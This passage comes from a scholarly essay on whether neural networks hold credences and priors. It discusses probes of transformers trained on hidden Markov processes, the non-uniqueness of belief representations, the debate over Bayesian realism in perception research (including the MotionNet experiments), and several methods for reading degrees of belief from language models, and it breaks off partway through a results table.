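Jerpelea trained two control networks. One learned from text that Gemma wrote without any pushes, and its $R^2$ was low. The other learned from text with the same eight pushes, but the state could jump to any of the other seven instead of only to a neighbour. A probe of this second network reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the ring documents. It did exactly as well as the main network on the part of each document before the first change of state, where knowing the ring doesn't help. Jerpelea concludes that the difference of 0.08 between the main network and this control comes from the main network having learned how the states follow one another.

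The network in the second control never encountered a ring, yet a probe for a posterior that assumes a ring recovered from it most of what it recovered from the main network. Most of the $R^2$ of 0.49 therefore reflects an ability to recognise eight slight biases in wording. Anyone reading credences from a probe could not tell from the $R^2$ alone which transition probabilities the network relied on.

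A further test gives better evidence that the main network learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged its activations for each state, using only tokens before the first change so that traces of the previous state could not make the averages for neighbouring states more alike. He then looked for a plane in which the eight averages form a circle. At layer 11, a circle in the true order accounted for 38 per cent of the variation among them, more than a circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the two controls, the true order ranked somewhere in the middle.

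### Hidden Markov models learned from a prompt

Pretrained language models can also learn a hidden Markov model in context. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave 12 open language models sequences generated by 75 hidden Markov models. As the sequences grew to thousands of symbols, the language models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knows the process.

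Dai and colleagues then probed Qwen-3-1.7B for that observer's posterior. In a case with three hidden states, the probe decoded it almost perfectly from layer 1 onward. A perfect match would be odd early in a sequence, because the model has to learn the process from the prompt. Even an ideal reasoner learning from so few symbols would not have the same posterior as an observer who already knew the process.

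To test whether the model uses the decoded information, they *patched* its activations. They ran one sequence through the model and, at one layer and position, substituted activations from another sequence with a different most probable state. If the model uses the information there, its prediction should shift to fit the second sequence. In later layers it did shift, even when they changed the activations only enough to alter the probe's reading. But for a process that changes slowly and emits noisy symbols, patching failed in the first three layers, although the probe worked well there. Replacing every activation at that position made no difference, so later layers must have got the information elsewhere. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the posterior was decodable but patching failed entirely.

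Dai and colleagues also probed for other quantities the model might be calculating. Of these, an estimate from a weighted sum of the last four symbols had the strongest effect on the model's predictions. They conclude that the models approximate the ideal predictions from a short window and do not perform optimal inference step by step. They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single process, and its weights almost exactly matched those of a predictor that uses only the last eight symbols.

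The weather example shows why a probe for the full posterior could miss this difference. An observer who starts from even odds and sees two wet days gives rain a probability of 0.701, and an endless run of wet days would raise that only to 0.723. A network that used only the last two days would therefore often come close to the ideal prediction. A probe could read an approximate posterior from such a network, even though the network never carries a belief from one day to the next.

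### Information the network contains and information it uses

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested the original Mess3 result in a similar way on the same trained network. An ordinary regression decoded the beliefs from the network's final activations with a mean squared error below 0.0001. They then made the smallest edit to the activations that would make the regression decode a chosen belief instead. They compared the network's output with the correct prediction for that belief and found that the edit had hardly changed the output.

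The cause lies in how regression assigns weights. For directions in which the activations vary independently, the weight on each is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance along the direction}}$$

A probe can put a very large weight on a direction in which the activations barely vary. If a probe puts a weight of 1 on a direction the network uses and 1,000 on one it ignores, the smallest edit that raises the reading by 0.2 moves the activations by about 0.0002 along the ignored direction and almost nothing along the used one. This edit changes the reading without changing the network's prediction. In the real probe, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5 per cent of the squared weight.

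*Ridge regression* limits the problem by penalising large weights. Emneby and colleagues fitted several such probes with different penalties and kept the one whose edits best controlled the output. It decoded the beliefs about 40 times less accurately than the ordinary regression, but the error after an edit fell from 0.214 to 0.002. So the network does use directions that carry information about beliefs, but the probe that best identifies them yields a visibly distorted triangle. This is probably because the beliefs are linear in the probabilities of the next symbol, whereas the final activations are linear in the logits, which are logarithmic in those probabilities.

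Successful decoding does not always depend on training. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and varied how clearly the symbols revealed the state. Probes recovered the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.93 when the states were easy to tell apart and 0.78 when they were hard to tell apart. Probes of *untrained* networks were about as accurate. A regression on the last four symbols was about as accurate as the trained networks in the easy case and much more accurate in the hard case. Random weights preserve some information about recent symbols, and in these processes recent symbols nearly determine the belief. In Mess3, by contrast, decoding improved greatly with training.

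X learned more by swapping activations between sequences. He sorted the activations into four groups, one for each hidden state. In the easy case, a replacement from a different group changed the trained network's output by 0.236, measured as KL divergence, and one from the same group by only 0.009. In the hard case, the changes were 0.003 and 0.001. The hidden state makes little difference to the best prediction in the hard case, so a network gains little by tracking it.

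Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a transformer on simulated poker games and used a two-layer neural network as a probe to estimate a player's chance of winning from the transformer's activations. These estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with chances estimated by simulation. But the player's cards are part of the input, and a probe this complex may itself have calculated the chance partly from them. The study adds little to the results from hidden Markov models, because it has no exact posterior to compare with and does not test whether the transformer uses the information.

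### Other vectors with the same predictions

Suppose that a probe decodes the correct belief state perfectly, the network learned it in training, and edits show that the network uses it. Does the network then have credences in the hidden states? The mathematics of prediction gives a reason for doubt. Starting from belief state $b$, the probability of the symbols $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ is

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = b\,T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_n)}\,\mathbf{1}$$

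Take any invertible matrix $M$. Multiplying by $M$ and then by its inverse changes nothing, so one can insert the pair between any two factors:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = (bM)(M^{-1}T^{(x_1)}M) \cdots (M^{-1}T^{(x_n)}M)(M^{-1}\mathbf{1})$$

This is a new description, with its own vector and its own matrices, that gives every sequence the same probability as before. For the weather, let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

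The belief state after one wet day, (0.74, 0.26), becomes (1.22, −0.22). The matrix for a wet day becomes

$$M^{-1}T^{(\text{wet})}M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.86 & -0.26 \\ 0.36 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the column of ones stays as it is. The rows of the new matrix add up to 0.6 and 0.4, so the probability of rain tomorrow is 1.22 × 0.6 − 0.22 × 0.4 = 0.644, the same as before. Yet 1.22 and −0.22 cannot be credences.

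Requiring the vectors and matrices to have no negative entries does not single out one model. A different $M$, with 1.1 on the diagonal and −0.1 elsewhere, turns the weather process into another genuine hidden Markov model. In this model, it rains on 75 per cent of days in one state and 25 per cent in the other, and the chance that the state changes overnight depends on whether the day was wet.

| Description | Rain in each state | Vector after one wet day | Probability of rain tomorrow |
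|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 and 0.20 | (0.74, 0.26) | 0.644 |
| Another hidden Markov model | 0.75 and 0.25 | (0.788, 0.212) | 0.644 |
| Not a hidden Markov model | 0.60 and 0.40 | (1.22, −0.22) | 0.644 |

This is more than a change of units, such as from metres to feet, because 0.74 and 0.788 are credences in different hypotheses about what causes the rain. The credences about rain itself stay the same.

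A linear probe cannot distinguish among the three rows. If $p$ is the first entry of the original vector, the corresponding entries in the other two rows are 1.2$p$ − 0.1 and 3$p$ − 1. A linear regression on the activations therefore predicts all three entries with the same $R^2$.

Interventions cannot distinguish between the three descriptions either. The smallest edit that moves the probe's reading of $p$ from 0.74 to 0.50 is also the smallest edit that moves 3$p$ − 1 from 1.22 to 0.50. Under all three descriptions, the edited network should then give rain a probability of 0.5, so its output will either confirm all of them or count against all of them.

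Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, but they expected transformers to learn beliefs over the states of a minimal one. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), Riechers, Elliott and Shai trained transformers and other networks on two processes, Bloch Walk and Moon, that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. Bloch Walk has a short description that uses the mathematics of a single quantum bit, and Moon's short description needs still more general mathematics, though the data are ordinary tokens and the networks run on ordinary computers. A linear regression again recovered the vectors of the short descriptions from the activations of trained networks, and did much worse with untrained ones.

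Riechers and colleagues call these vectors beliefs, but there is no finite set of hidden states that their entries could be credences in. Riechers and Elliott (2025) note more generally, in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, that when the smallest description of a process is not a hidden Markov model, one cannot usually interpret its vector as a probability distribution over hidden states. The method of Shai and colleagues therefore succeeds in the same way whether or not hidden-state credences are available, so its success with Mess3 cannot show that the network has them.

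Riechers and Elliott show how to convert any correct description of a process into a standard form, built from the probabilities of selected sequences of symbols. Two descriptions make the same predictions exactly when they have the same standard form. In the weather example, the probability of rain tomorrow is enough to recover the vector in any row of the table. Decoding and intervention best support the claim that the network tracks the features of the past that matter for predicting future symbols. If the network has credences at all, the evidence is strongest for credences about future symbols, because every correct description gives those symbols the same probabilities.

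### Reasons to prefer one set of hidden states

The experimenter who reads 0.74 from the activations has already chosen the two spells as the hidden states. The probe and the list of hidden states together form an interpretation map, and the list needs its own justification.

The arrangement of a network's activations can provide part of the reason to prefer one description over another. In the experiment with five parallel processes, a description that mixed the processes together could make the same predictions, but it would not fit the separate groups of dimensions found in the activations. This is a reason to say that the network represents the processes separately. It does not settle how to describe each process, because the same choice of matrices remains within each group, and two of the five processes were Bloch Walks.

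The ring in Jerpelea's experiment is similar. His averages show that the network places states closer together when one tends to follow the other. That supports his division of the text into eight kinds, because he could not have found this order if the network did not distinguish between them. But the network received only the words that Gemma wrote, not Gemma's activations. A state that he describes as a credence that the third direction is active could equally be a credence that certain words are currently more likely.

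One could also appeal to the process that produced the training data. Suppose that one laboratory generates weather records with the original model and another uses the model with rain rates of 0.75 and 0.25. If the records happen to be identical, the trained networks are too. If the content of a network's credences depends on what it learned from, the first network has credence 0.74 in one kind of spell, and the second has credence 0.788 in another. Here, unlike with the networks trained on speeds and sizes, facts outside the network change the strength of the credence as well as its subject. A critic could reply that the hidden states affected training only through the symbols, and that one can explain why the network predicts well without mentioning those states.

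Different training data could narrow the choice. Suppose the sequence included occasional announcements from a weather station of which kind of spell had begun. The two hidden Markov models would no longer be interchangeable, because a network would have to predict the announcements too. A probability of 0.74 for "unsettled" whenever an announcement was due would favour the original model over its rival. This would still be a prediction about a word, and further evidence would be needed to connect the word to the weather.

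## Telling a stored prior from behaviour that imitates one

Researchers who agree on which hypotheses a network's credences concern can still disagree about whether it has a prior over them. The network might store a prior and combine it with each new piece of evidence, or it might have learned which answers to give to which inputs and store nothing that functions as a prior.

Suppose a system estimates the velocity of objects that move left or right, counting rightward motion as positive. Its prior is a bell curve centred on zero with variance 4, so it expects slow movement. Each measurement contains random error, with variance 1 in clear air and 4 in fog. To keep its average squared error as small as possible, the system should multiply the measurement by

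$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the prior and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error. The multiplier is 0.8 in clear air and 0.5 in fog, so a measurement of 10 becomes an estimate of 8 or 5. A rival system could learn those two multipliers by trial and error and store them in a table. It would give the same estimates without a prior.

### Realism and the pea plants

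On Rescorla's realist view, a successful Bayesian model describes a causal process in which the prior and the likelihood combine with the sensory input to produce a posterior, which then produces the estimate. Instrumentalists accept only that the model describes the relation between inputs and estimates. A realist reading would be true of the first velocity system and false of the table.

In *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, Williams and Drayson separate the dispute between realists and instrumentalists from the choice between modelling a mechanism and modelling only inputs and outputs. They argue that a model can be true and explain something even if it leaves out the mechanism. So one could be a realist about a Bayesian account of what the table does. But the claim that a network stores a prior is about its mechanism, so matching outputs are not enough to support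 it.

The philosopher Ned Block doubts that psychologists have enough evidence for such claims. He argues that evolution favours animals that behave roughly as Bayesian norms recommend, but that it may have produced this behaviour without any representation of probabilities. His example is an experiment in which Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided the roots of each pea plant between two pots. Both pots had the same average nutrient level, but it was constant in one and varied in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low.

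This pattern maximizes expected utility for some utilities. If a plant needs 5 units to survive, a steady 7 is better than an even chance of 4 or 10, but an even chance of 0 or 6 is better than a steady 3. Block is fairly sure that pea plants represent none of these quantities, since they have no nervous system. He thinks the same could be true of our perceptual systems.

Rescorla agrees about the plants but rejects the comparison. A system can respond to an objective probability without having a credence about it. For example, a machine's output might depend on how often a coin lands heads. Bayesian descriptions are also easy to give. One could say that a lectern stays still because it wants to be in the best place in the universe and is certain that it is already there, but this adds nothing to the physics. Dener and colleagues did not propose a prior or a likelihood for the plants.

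The model of dead reckoning, by contrast, specifies both and makes several successful predictions. It predicts that people will overshoot more when the visual cues to their own motion are poor, because the slow-speed prior then has more influence. An older model, in which people lose track of part of the distance as they go, does not. The Bayesian model also explains why people stop short of distant targets.

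Rescorla concedes that a system could simulate Bayesian inference without performing it. It might consult a look-up table or, more realistically, learn from rewards which response to give to each input. He thinks nobody has developed this possibility into a model that explains as much as the Bayesian one, and that it isn't worth taking seriously until someone does.

Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, think realism about Bayes is unwarranted and name Rescorla among those who hold it. Every creature has to cope with uncertainty, but it might not use probabilities to do so. They consider five other mathematical frameworks, including imprecise probability, which can represent uncertainty with a range of values instead of a single credence. They conclude that the Bayesian approach is not simpler, more unifying or more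 rational than the alternatives, and that it is contentious whether the evidence favours it overall.

They also suggest that researchers may choose Bayesian models partly because statistics and machine learning offer so many tools for building them. If so, the shortage of rival models is weak evidence that none would succeed. Still, Rescorla asks his opponents for a model of a particular illusion, and a general framework is not one.

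### The argument from altered priors

Rescorla also argues from how behaviour changes. In a study by Petzschner and Glasauer, people travelled a distance in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce it. Their attempts were biased towards the average distance in that session, whether the session used short, medium or long distances. A realist can say that the prior shifts to match the distances people encounter, which shifts their estimates too. An instrumentalist can accept that the estimates shift but, Rescorla argues, has no principled reason to expect them to. Learning from reward would not explain the shift, because participants received no feedback once they had finished a few practice trials.

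Block replies that whatever simulates the effect of a prior might also simulate the effect of a change in that prior. Rescorla answers that his argument is an inference to the best explanation, so an opponent needs a specific alternative that explains the shift at least as well.

A simple alternative is to add 0.8 times the current measurement to 0.2 times the average of recent ones. This rule turns a measurement of 10 into an estimate of 9 after a run of measurements averaging 5, and into an estimate of 11 after a run averaging 15. It produces the bias without feedback or a probability distribution. But it gives the recent average the same weight no matter how noisy the current measurement is, whereas a Bayesian would rely on the average more in fog. A shift towards the average is therefore weak evidence for a stored prior. How the shift varies with the quality of the evidence is more informative,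 and Rescorla reports that Bayesian models match detailed patterns in the size of such biases.

### Networks trained without probabilities

A network trained on right answers can learn more than a lookup table. In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) trained small networks on nine tasks of the kind psychologists use to study perception under uncertainty. In one task, the network had to estimate a quantity from two noisy signals. Each signal came from 50 simulated neurons that fired at random around an average rate. A setting called the gain controlled how strongly they fired, and a higher gain made the signal more reliable.

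In other tasks, networks had to track a changing quantity, judge whether two signals had a common cause, or look for a target among distractors. After each trial, the training program used only the true value or the correct category, never a probability.

This feedback can still teach a network to approximate a posterior. Several true values can produce the same pattern of firing, so no single answer to that pattern is always right. The mean of the posterior gives the smallest average squared error. For a choice between categories, the posterior probabilities, as outputs, minimise the training error.

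For numerical answers, Orhan and Ma scored each network by how far its error exceeded the ideal:

$$100 \times \frac{E_{\text{network}} - E_{\text{ideal}}}{E_{\text{ideal}}}$$

where $E$ is the root-mean-square error. A network with an error of 2.2 where the ideal is 2.0 scores 10 per cent. For categories they measured information loss, which is 0 per cent for a network that reproduces the posterior exactly and 100 per cent for one that guesses at random according to the prior. The networks came close to the ideal in all the tasks. Rules that ignored how reliable each signal was did much worse, except in one task where the ideal answer does not depend on reliability.

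The networks also worked on combinations of gains that were not in their training data. Orhan and Ma trained one network on just 50 examples, in which both signals had a gain of 5 or both had a gain of 25. They then tested it with gains that differed by up to a factor of five in either direction. Its error was 10.9 per cent above the ideal, and it correctly gave more weight to the more reliable signal. A lookup table of the trained pairs would have no entry for a gain of 5 with a gain of 25.

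Orhan and Ma attribute this success partly to the structure of the task. At high gains, the ideal estimate is close to an average of the neurons' preferred values, with each neuron's value counted once per spike. If one signal produces 20 spikes with an average preferred value of 10, and the other produces 4 with an average of 16, the estimate is (20 × 10 + 4 × 16) / 24 = 11. The same formula works for every pair of gains, and it favours the more reliable signal because that signal has more spikes. A network that learned something like this formula would generalise well without representing reliability separately.

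They therefore tested whether a network also retained the width of the posterior, which the original task did not require. They froze its hidden layer, connected it to a new network that received a third signal, and trained the new parts to combine all three signals. Weighting the third signal properly required information about how reliable the first two were. The combined network came close to ideal performance, so the frozen layer must have kept most of this information. In some tasks the layer encoded reliability in the proportion of active units, and a more reliable input activated fewer units more strongly.

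Like a successful probe, this result shows that the information was available, but not that the original network used it. Tracking a changing quantity provides better evidence of use, because a network has to account for how uncertain its previous estimate was when combining it with a new signal of varying quality.

However, these experiments varied the reliability of the evidence, and hence the likelihood, but not how often each stimulus appeared. They therefore cannot show whether a network has a prior that can change while the rest of its inference stays the same. Orhan and Ma acknowledge that even changing the target or distractors in the search task would require retraining the network.

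### MotionNet

In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) used a network to test Rescorla's leading example, the slow-speed prior. People tend to see a moving pattern as slower when it has low contrast (little difference between its light and dark parts). Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson had explained this and several related illusions by supposing that the visual system expects slow movement and relies more on that expectation when contrast is low.

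Rideaux and Welchman trained their network, MotionNet, on 64,000 six-frame clips, which they made by moving small patches of 200 photographs. They used eight directions and eight speeds, from 0.8 to 3.8 pixels per frame, with 1,000 clips for every combination, so slow movement was no more common than fast movement. MotionNet had one layer of 128 filters and an output unit for each combination of speed and direction. It classified about 80 per cent of new clips correctly, compared with 1.6 per cent expected by chance.

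MotionNet nevertheless estimated lower speeds for low-contrast patterns. It reproduced another illusion that the slow-speed prior was meant to explain, in which a narrow, faint rhombus moving right seems to move diagonally.

Rideaux and Welchman inspected the network's insides and found the cause in the units' biases, which they call offsets. Lower contrast shrinks a unit's weighted inputs but doesn't change its offset. Suppose the slow unit's total for a pattern is 2 times the contrast plus 0.3, and the fast unit's total is 3 times the contrast. At a contrast of 1, the fast unit has the higher total, 3 to 2.3, but at 0.2 the slow unit does, 0.7 to 0.6. In MotionNet, output units that represented slower speeds tended to have higher offsets, with a correlation of −0.99 between speed and average offset. Someone who found these offsets without knowing about the training clips could easily have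 taken them for a stored slow-speed prior.

The offsets reflect the fact that neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness. A window that moves slowly over a picture therefore covers less variation than one that moves quickly. In 5,000 clips, the correlation between speed and contrast, measured across both space and time, was 0.19. This weak correlation makes low contrast a sign of slow movement, which a network can use to classify clips more accurately.

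To check this explanation, Rideaux and Welchman trained further networks on altered clips.

| Training clips | Frequency of speeds | Low-contrast patterns look |
|---|---|---|
| Original | equal | slower |
| Link between speed and contrast reversed | equal | faster |
| More slow movement | slow twice as common as fast | slower |
| More fast movement | fast twice as common as slow | slower |

Reversing the link reversed the illusion, but making fast movement more common did not. Blurring the photographs, which makes neighbouring points more alike, strengthened the networks' bias towards slow speeds, and sharpening the photographs weakened it.

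They then tested eight people, who watched two patches of drifting stripes and chose the faster one. In some trials, one patch had low contrast. In others, one patch's speed fluctuated from frame to frame around the same average, which made the speed harder to judge without changing the contrast. If people relied on a slow-speed prior whenever the evidence was poor, both changes should have made the patch look slower. Low contrast did, but fluctuating speed had no clear effect, even though people's answers were less consistent in that condition. The difference in bias between the two conditions was statistically significant.

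### What a realist can answer

MotionNet comes close to the specific alternative that Rescorla asked for. He cites the success of the slow-speed model as a reason to believe in the prior, but MotionNet shows the same biases even though it was trained without any excess of slow movement. Fitting the illusions is therefore not enough to show that a system has this prior.

But the network may still be approximately Bayesian. Suppose that slow and fast clips are equally common, and that 60 per cent of slow clips and 40 per cent of fast ones have low contrast. After seeing low contrast, an ideal observer has a credence in slow movement of

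$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.6$$

The observer's prior is flat, and the preference for slow movement comes entirely from the likelihood. Rideaux and Welchman accept that such a Bayesian account could still hold, objecting only that earlier models had the wrong source of prior knowledge.

They also contrast MotionNet, which adds its offsets, with the Bayesian model, which multiplies the prior by the likelihood. This difference matters less than it seems, because MotionNet's last step turns each total into a probability by taking its exponential, and $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$. Adding an offset therefore multiplies the unit's share of the probability, as a prior would. The offset could reflect either a prior or a likelihood, like the rain classifier's intercept.

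A realist can therefore give up the slow-speed prior and still claim that the visual system has credences about speed. But the argument from explanatory success then becomes a less reliable guide to *which* credences a system has, a serious problem for anyone who wants to attribute a particular prior to a network.

The implications for human perception are less clear, because MotionNet has no eye movements or feedback connections and learned from labelled examples. The human experiment is more direct evidence, but with eight participants it could easily have missed a moderate bias in the fluctuating condition. A realist might also suggest that people judge the speed at each moment accurately and lose precision only when they average over time, after the prior has had its effect.

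Rideaux and Welchman also did not test dead reckoning, where the prior concerns one's own speed. In their dead-reckoning experiment, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues made the visual cues less reliable by spacing out the elements on the virtual ground. This may also have reduced contrast, so a similar explanation is worth testing there.

Rescorla cites evidence that people's bias towards slow speeds changes quickly after they see fast movement. This suggests that the frequency of different speeds does affect people's bias, even though MotionNet's bias survived training on mostly fast clips. But exposure to a new stimulus can change things other than the prior. Stocker and Simoncelli, in *Sensory Adaptation within a Bayesian Framework for Perception*, note that the perceptual effects of adaptation seem inconsistent with a changed prior. They propose that adaptation makes sensory measurements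 more precise over the range of recent stimuli, which changes the likelihood.

### Changing the frequencies or the costs

In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) argue that near-ideal performance is a necessary but weak test of Bayesian inference, because a process that hardly resembles Bayesian inference can achieve it. They propose testing for *transfer*, that is, whether what a system has learned in one situation carries over at once to another.

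For example, suppose fast objects become rarer, so that the variance of velocities falls from 4 to 1. Both velocity systems practise with feedback in clear air, and the experimenter then tests them in fog without feedback.

| System | Multiplier in clear air | Multiplier in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Both, before the change | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Stored prior, after practice in clear air | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Table, after practice in clear air | 0.5 | 0.5 |

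The system with a prior revises it in clear air and uses the revised prior in fog. The system with a table keeps its entry for fog at 0.5 until it gets feedback in fog.

People sometimes pass such tests. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, describe an experiment by Sato and Kording in which people learned a new prior with one level of sensory noise and immediately applied it at another. Their own results were mixed. Participants looked for a hidden octopus using a cloud of eight dots scattered around it. They also learned from feedback where black and white octopuses tended to be, and one colour varied more in position than the other. After three blocks of trials, the experimenters introduced clouds twice as spread out as any before.

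For the octopus with the narrower range, an ideal observer would have reduced the weight on the dots from 0.47 to 0.18. The participants did not reduce it significantly. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the two kinds of octopus differed in how much their positions varied. These participants gave the new clouds less weight, but still far more than an ideal observer would have. Failing a transfer test is therefore weak evidence that a system has no prior, since it may have one and combine it badly with new evidence.

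Changing the penalties for errors tests whether a system represents the uncertainty in its estimates. Suppose the penalty for underestimating a velocity becomes three times the penalty for overestimating it by the same amount. The best estimate is then the 75th percentile of the posterior. With the original prior and a measurement of 10, the estimate should rise from 8 to 8.6 in clear air and from 5 to 6.0 in fog, where the posterior is wider. A system that has the posterior can work out both adjustments once it knows the new penalties. The table cannot, because it doesn't record how uncertain its estimates are. The prior implied by the new estimates should still have a variance of 4. If it seems to change with the penalties, the experimenter has probably mistaken part of the utility for a prior.

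Such tests work only on a network that can register the change. MotionNet cannot, because its weights are fixed after training and it processes each clip separately. An experimenter could retrain MotionNet on clear clips with new frequencies and then test it on faint ones, or use a network that retains information about recent inputs. Even if the network passed, Block could say that it had learned to imitate a change of prior, especially if its training had included many such changes.

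If the subject is a network rather than a person, the experimenter can then look for the internal activity that changes when fast objects become rare, and copy it into a run from the old environment. If that activity encodes the prior, the multipliers should fall from 0.8 to 0.5 in clear air and from 0.5 to 0.2 in fog, and the network should still respond to new penalties by the same rule. The experimenter would also have to vary speed and contrast independently, because the copied activity might otherwise carry information about contrast, as MotionNet's offsets did.

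## Probing language models for degrees of belief

Testing for a stored prior requires an experimenter to control how often events occur. Nobody controlled the frequencies behind the text that large language models are trained on, and for most questions put to such a model, nobody knows the correct posterior. Researchers therefore look for a model's credences in what it writes and in its activations. Chalmers calls the wider aim propositional interpretability, which means describing an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, including how strongly it believes them, ideally in a running log of those attitudes.

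### Four readings of one credence

Researchers have at least four ways to read a model's credence in a proposition, such as Keeling and Street's example that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. Some invented figures show how these readings could disagree for a single model.

| Reading | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of assent | Ask whether Fincher directed it, and compare the token probabilities of "yes" (0.72) and "no" (0.08) | 0.90 |
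| Stated probability | Ask how confident the model is that he did | 0.99 |
| Frequency of sampled answers | Ask 100 times who directed it, and count the replies that name Fincher (60) | 0.60 |
| Probe | Train a classifier on activations from true and false sentences, then apply it to this one | 0.80 |

The first and third readings can differ even if the model's credences about the film have not changed, because the yes-or-no question supplies Fincher's name while the open question allows other directors' names as answers. Sampling also depends on the user's settings. In *top-p sampling*, the program draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold. If "David" has probability 0.6 as the first word of the answer and the threshold is 0.5, every answer will begin with "David". Keeling and Street suggest a threshold of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities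 unchanged.

The probability of assent leaves out the remaining 0.20. Keeling and Street object that some of it belongs to replies such as "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the proposition. They see no obvious way to combine a 70 per cent probability of "yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably". *Are language models rational?* excludes such replies on purpose, because a model's hedges ought to match its credence, and nobody could check whether they do if the hedges helped define it. This is a fair reason to exclude them, but it does not show that the other replies measure credence. Rewording the question can also change the result. And the definition covers only what the paper calls revealed belief, so it would fail for a model that answers contrary to what it believes.

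When a language model states a probability, that number is one random draw from those it might have given. Training can make these numbers more accurate without making them reports of the model's own credences, because the model could learn to imitate a well-calibrated speaker.

Different ways of measuring a real model's credences can give conflicting results. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered yes to all 1,200 questions in a test where half the correct answers were no. A probe of its activations was right 89.8 per cent of the time. The sampled answers would suggest a credence near 1 in every proposition tested. The probability the model assigns to "yes" might agree better with the probe, since a model that always answers yes could still give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for true statements and 0.6 for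 false ones.

When a probe and a model's stated probability disagree, the stated probability may be the one that matches the model's credence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes recovered a well-calibrated confidence signal from a forecasting model whose stated probabilities were overconfident. (Forecasts are well calibrated if, for instance, 70 per cent of the events given a probability of 0.7 happen.) It concludes that the model's reports are more at fault than its self-knowledge. But suppose the model has credence 0.9 in a class of events that happen 70 per cent of the time. A probe trained on the outcomes of those events would learn to output 0.7 for that internal state. The probe would be well calibrated, but a stated probability of 0.9 would accurately report the model's overconfident belief.

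A third study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), compares linear probes with two other measures in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The probes accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in the model's stated confidence and 58 per cent of the variation in a separate, calibrated score. They predicted poorly whether its answers were right, ranking a right answer above a wrong one only 59 per cent of the time. The paper suggests that both measures imperfectly reflect one richer internal representation, but two partly separate signals would also fit these figures.

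Better models may give more consistent responses. Smolin and Wilder infer one hidden degree of belief from many of a model's responses. In the best models, a single stated probability gives over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of that inferred belief, but in weak models it is a much worse summary.

### Stated probabilities that do not add up

Stated probabilities can also conflict with one another. In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. One pair was rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. They asked separately about each event and about combinations of the two, then put the answers into equations such as

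$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

The axioms of probability require the left-hand side of each equation to equal zero. The models' answers gave totals above zero, as people's answers do, and the excess was larger when an equation had more added terms than subtracted ones. Larger models came closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

This does not show that the models had incoherent credences. Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation in which each answer starts from a coherent underlying probability $\theta$. The system draws $N$ samples from it and combines them with a prior of strength $\beta$ that pulls the answer towards 0.5. The average answer is then

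$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, this is $0.8\theta + 0.1$. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain, and 0.7 for one or the other. The average answers are then 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, so the equation gives $0.50 + 0.26 - 0.66 = 0.10$ instead of zero. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, predicts much the same pattern, and the models' answers did not clearly favour either theory. Answering 0.5 to every question would also produce errors that grow with the imbalance between added and subtracted terms. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that coherent credences lie behind the answers.

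### Recovering probabilities from embeddings

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for those coherent probabilities in a model's activations. They used dice because the true probabilities are easy to calculate. They wrote 1,728 questions, such as how likely several rolls are to give a certain total, and paired each with a question about how likely the event is not to happen. They tested on another 480 pairs, which used combinations of dice not in the first set. The main model was Gemma-2-9b-instruct.

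For each question, they recorded the final layer's activations at the last token, which they call an embedding. They then trained a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each embedding into ten numbers and a decoder rebuilds the embedding from them. They added a second task. The program reverses the sign of the first of the ten numbers, leaves the other nine alone, and trains the decoder to produce the embedding of the complementary question. If this works, the first number, $z$, carries what distinguishes a question from its complement. Zhu and colleagues treat $z$ as the logarithm of the odds on the event, which gives

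$$P = \frac{e^{z}}{1 + e^{z}}$$

If $z$ is 1, the probability is 0.73. Reversing its sign gives 0.27, and the two add up to 1. The training uses neither the true probabilities nor the ones Gemma states.

In the test, the encoder handles the two questions of a pair separately, so their probabilities may not sum to 1. Incoherence is how far their sum is from 1.

| Probabilities for the test questions | Average incoherence | Correlation with truth | Mean squared error |
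|---|---|---|---|
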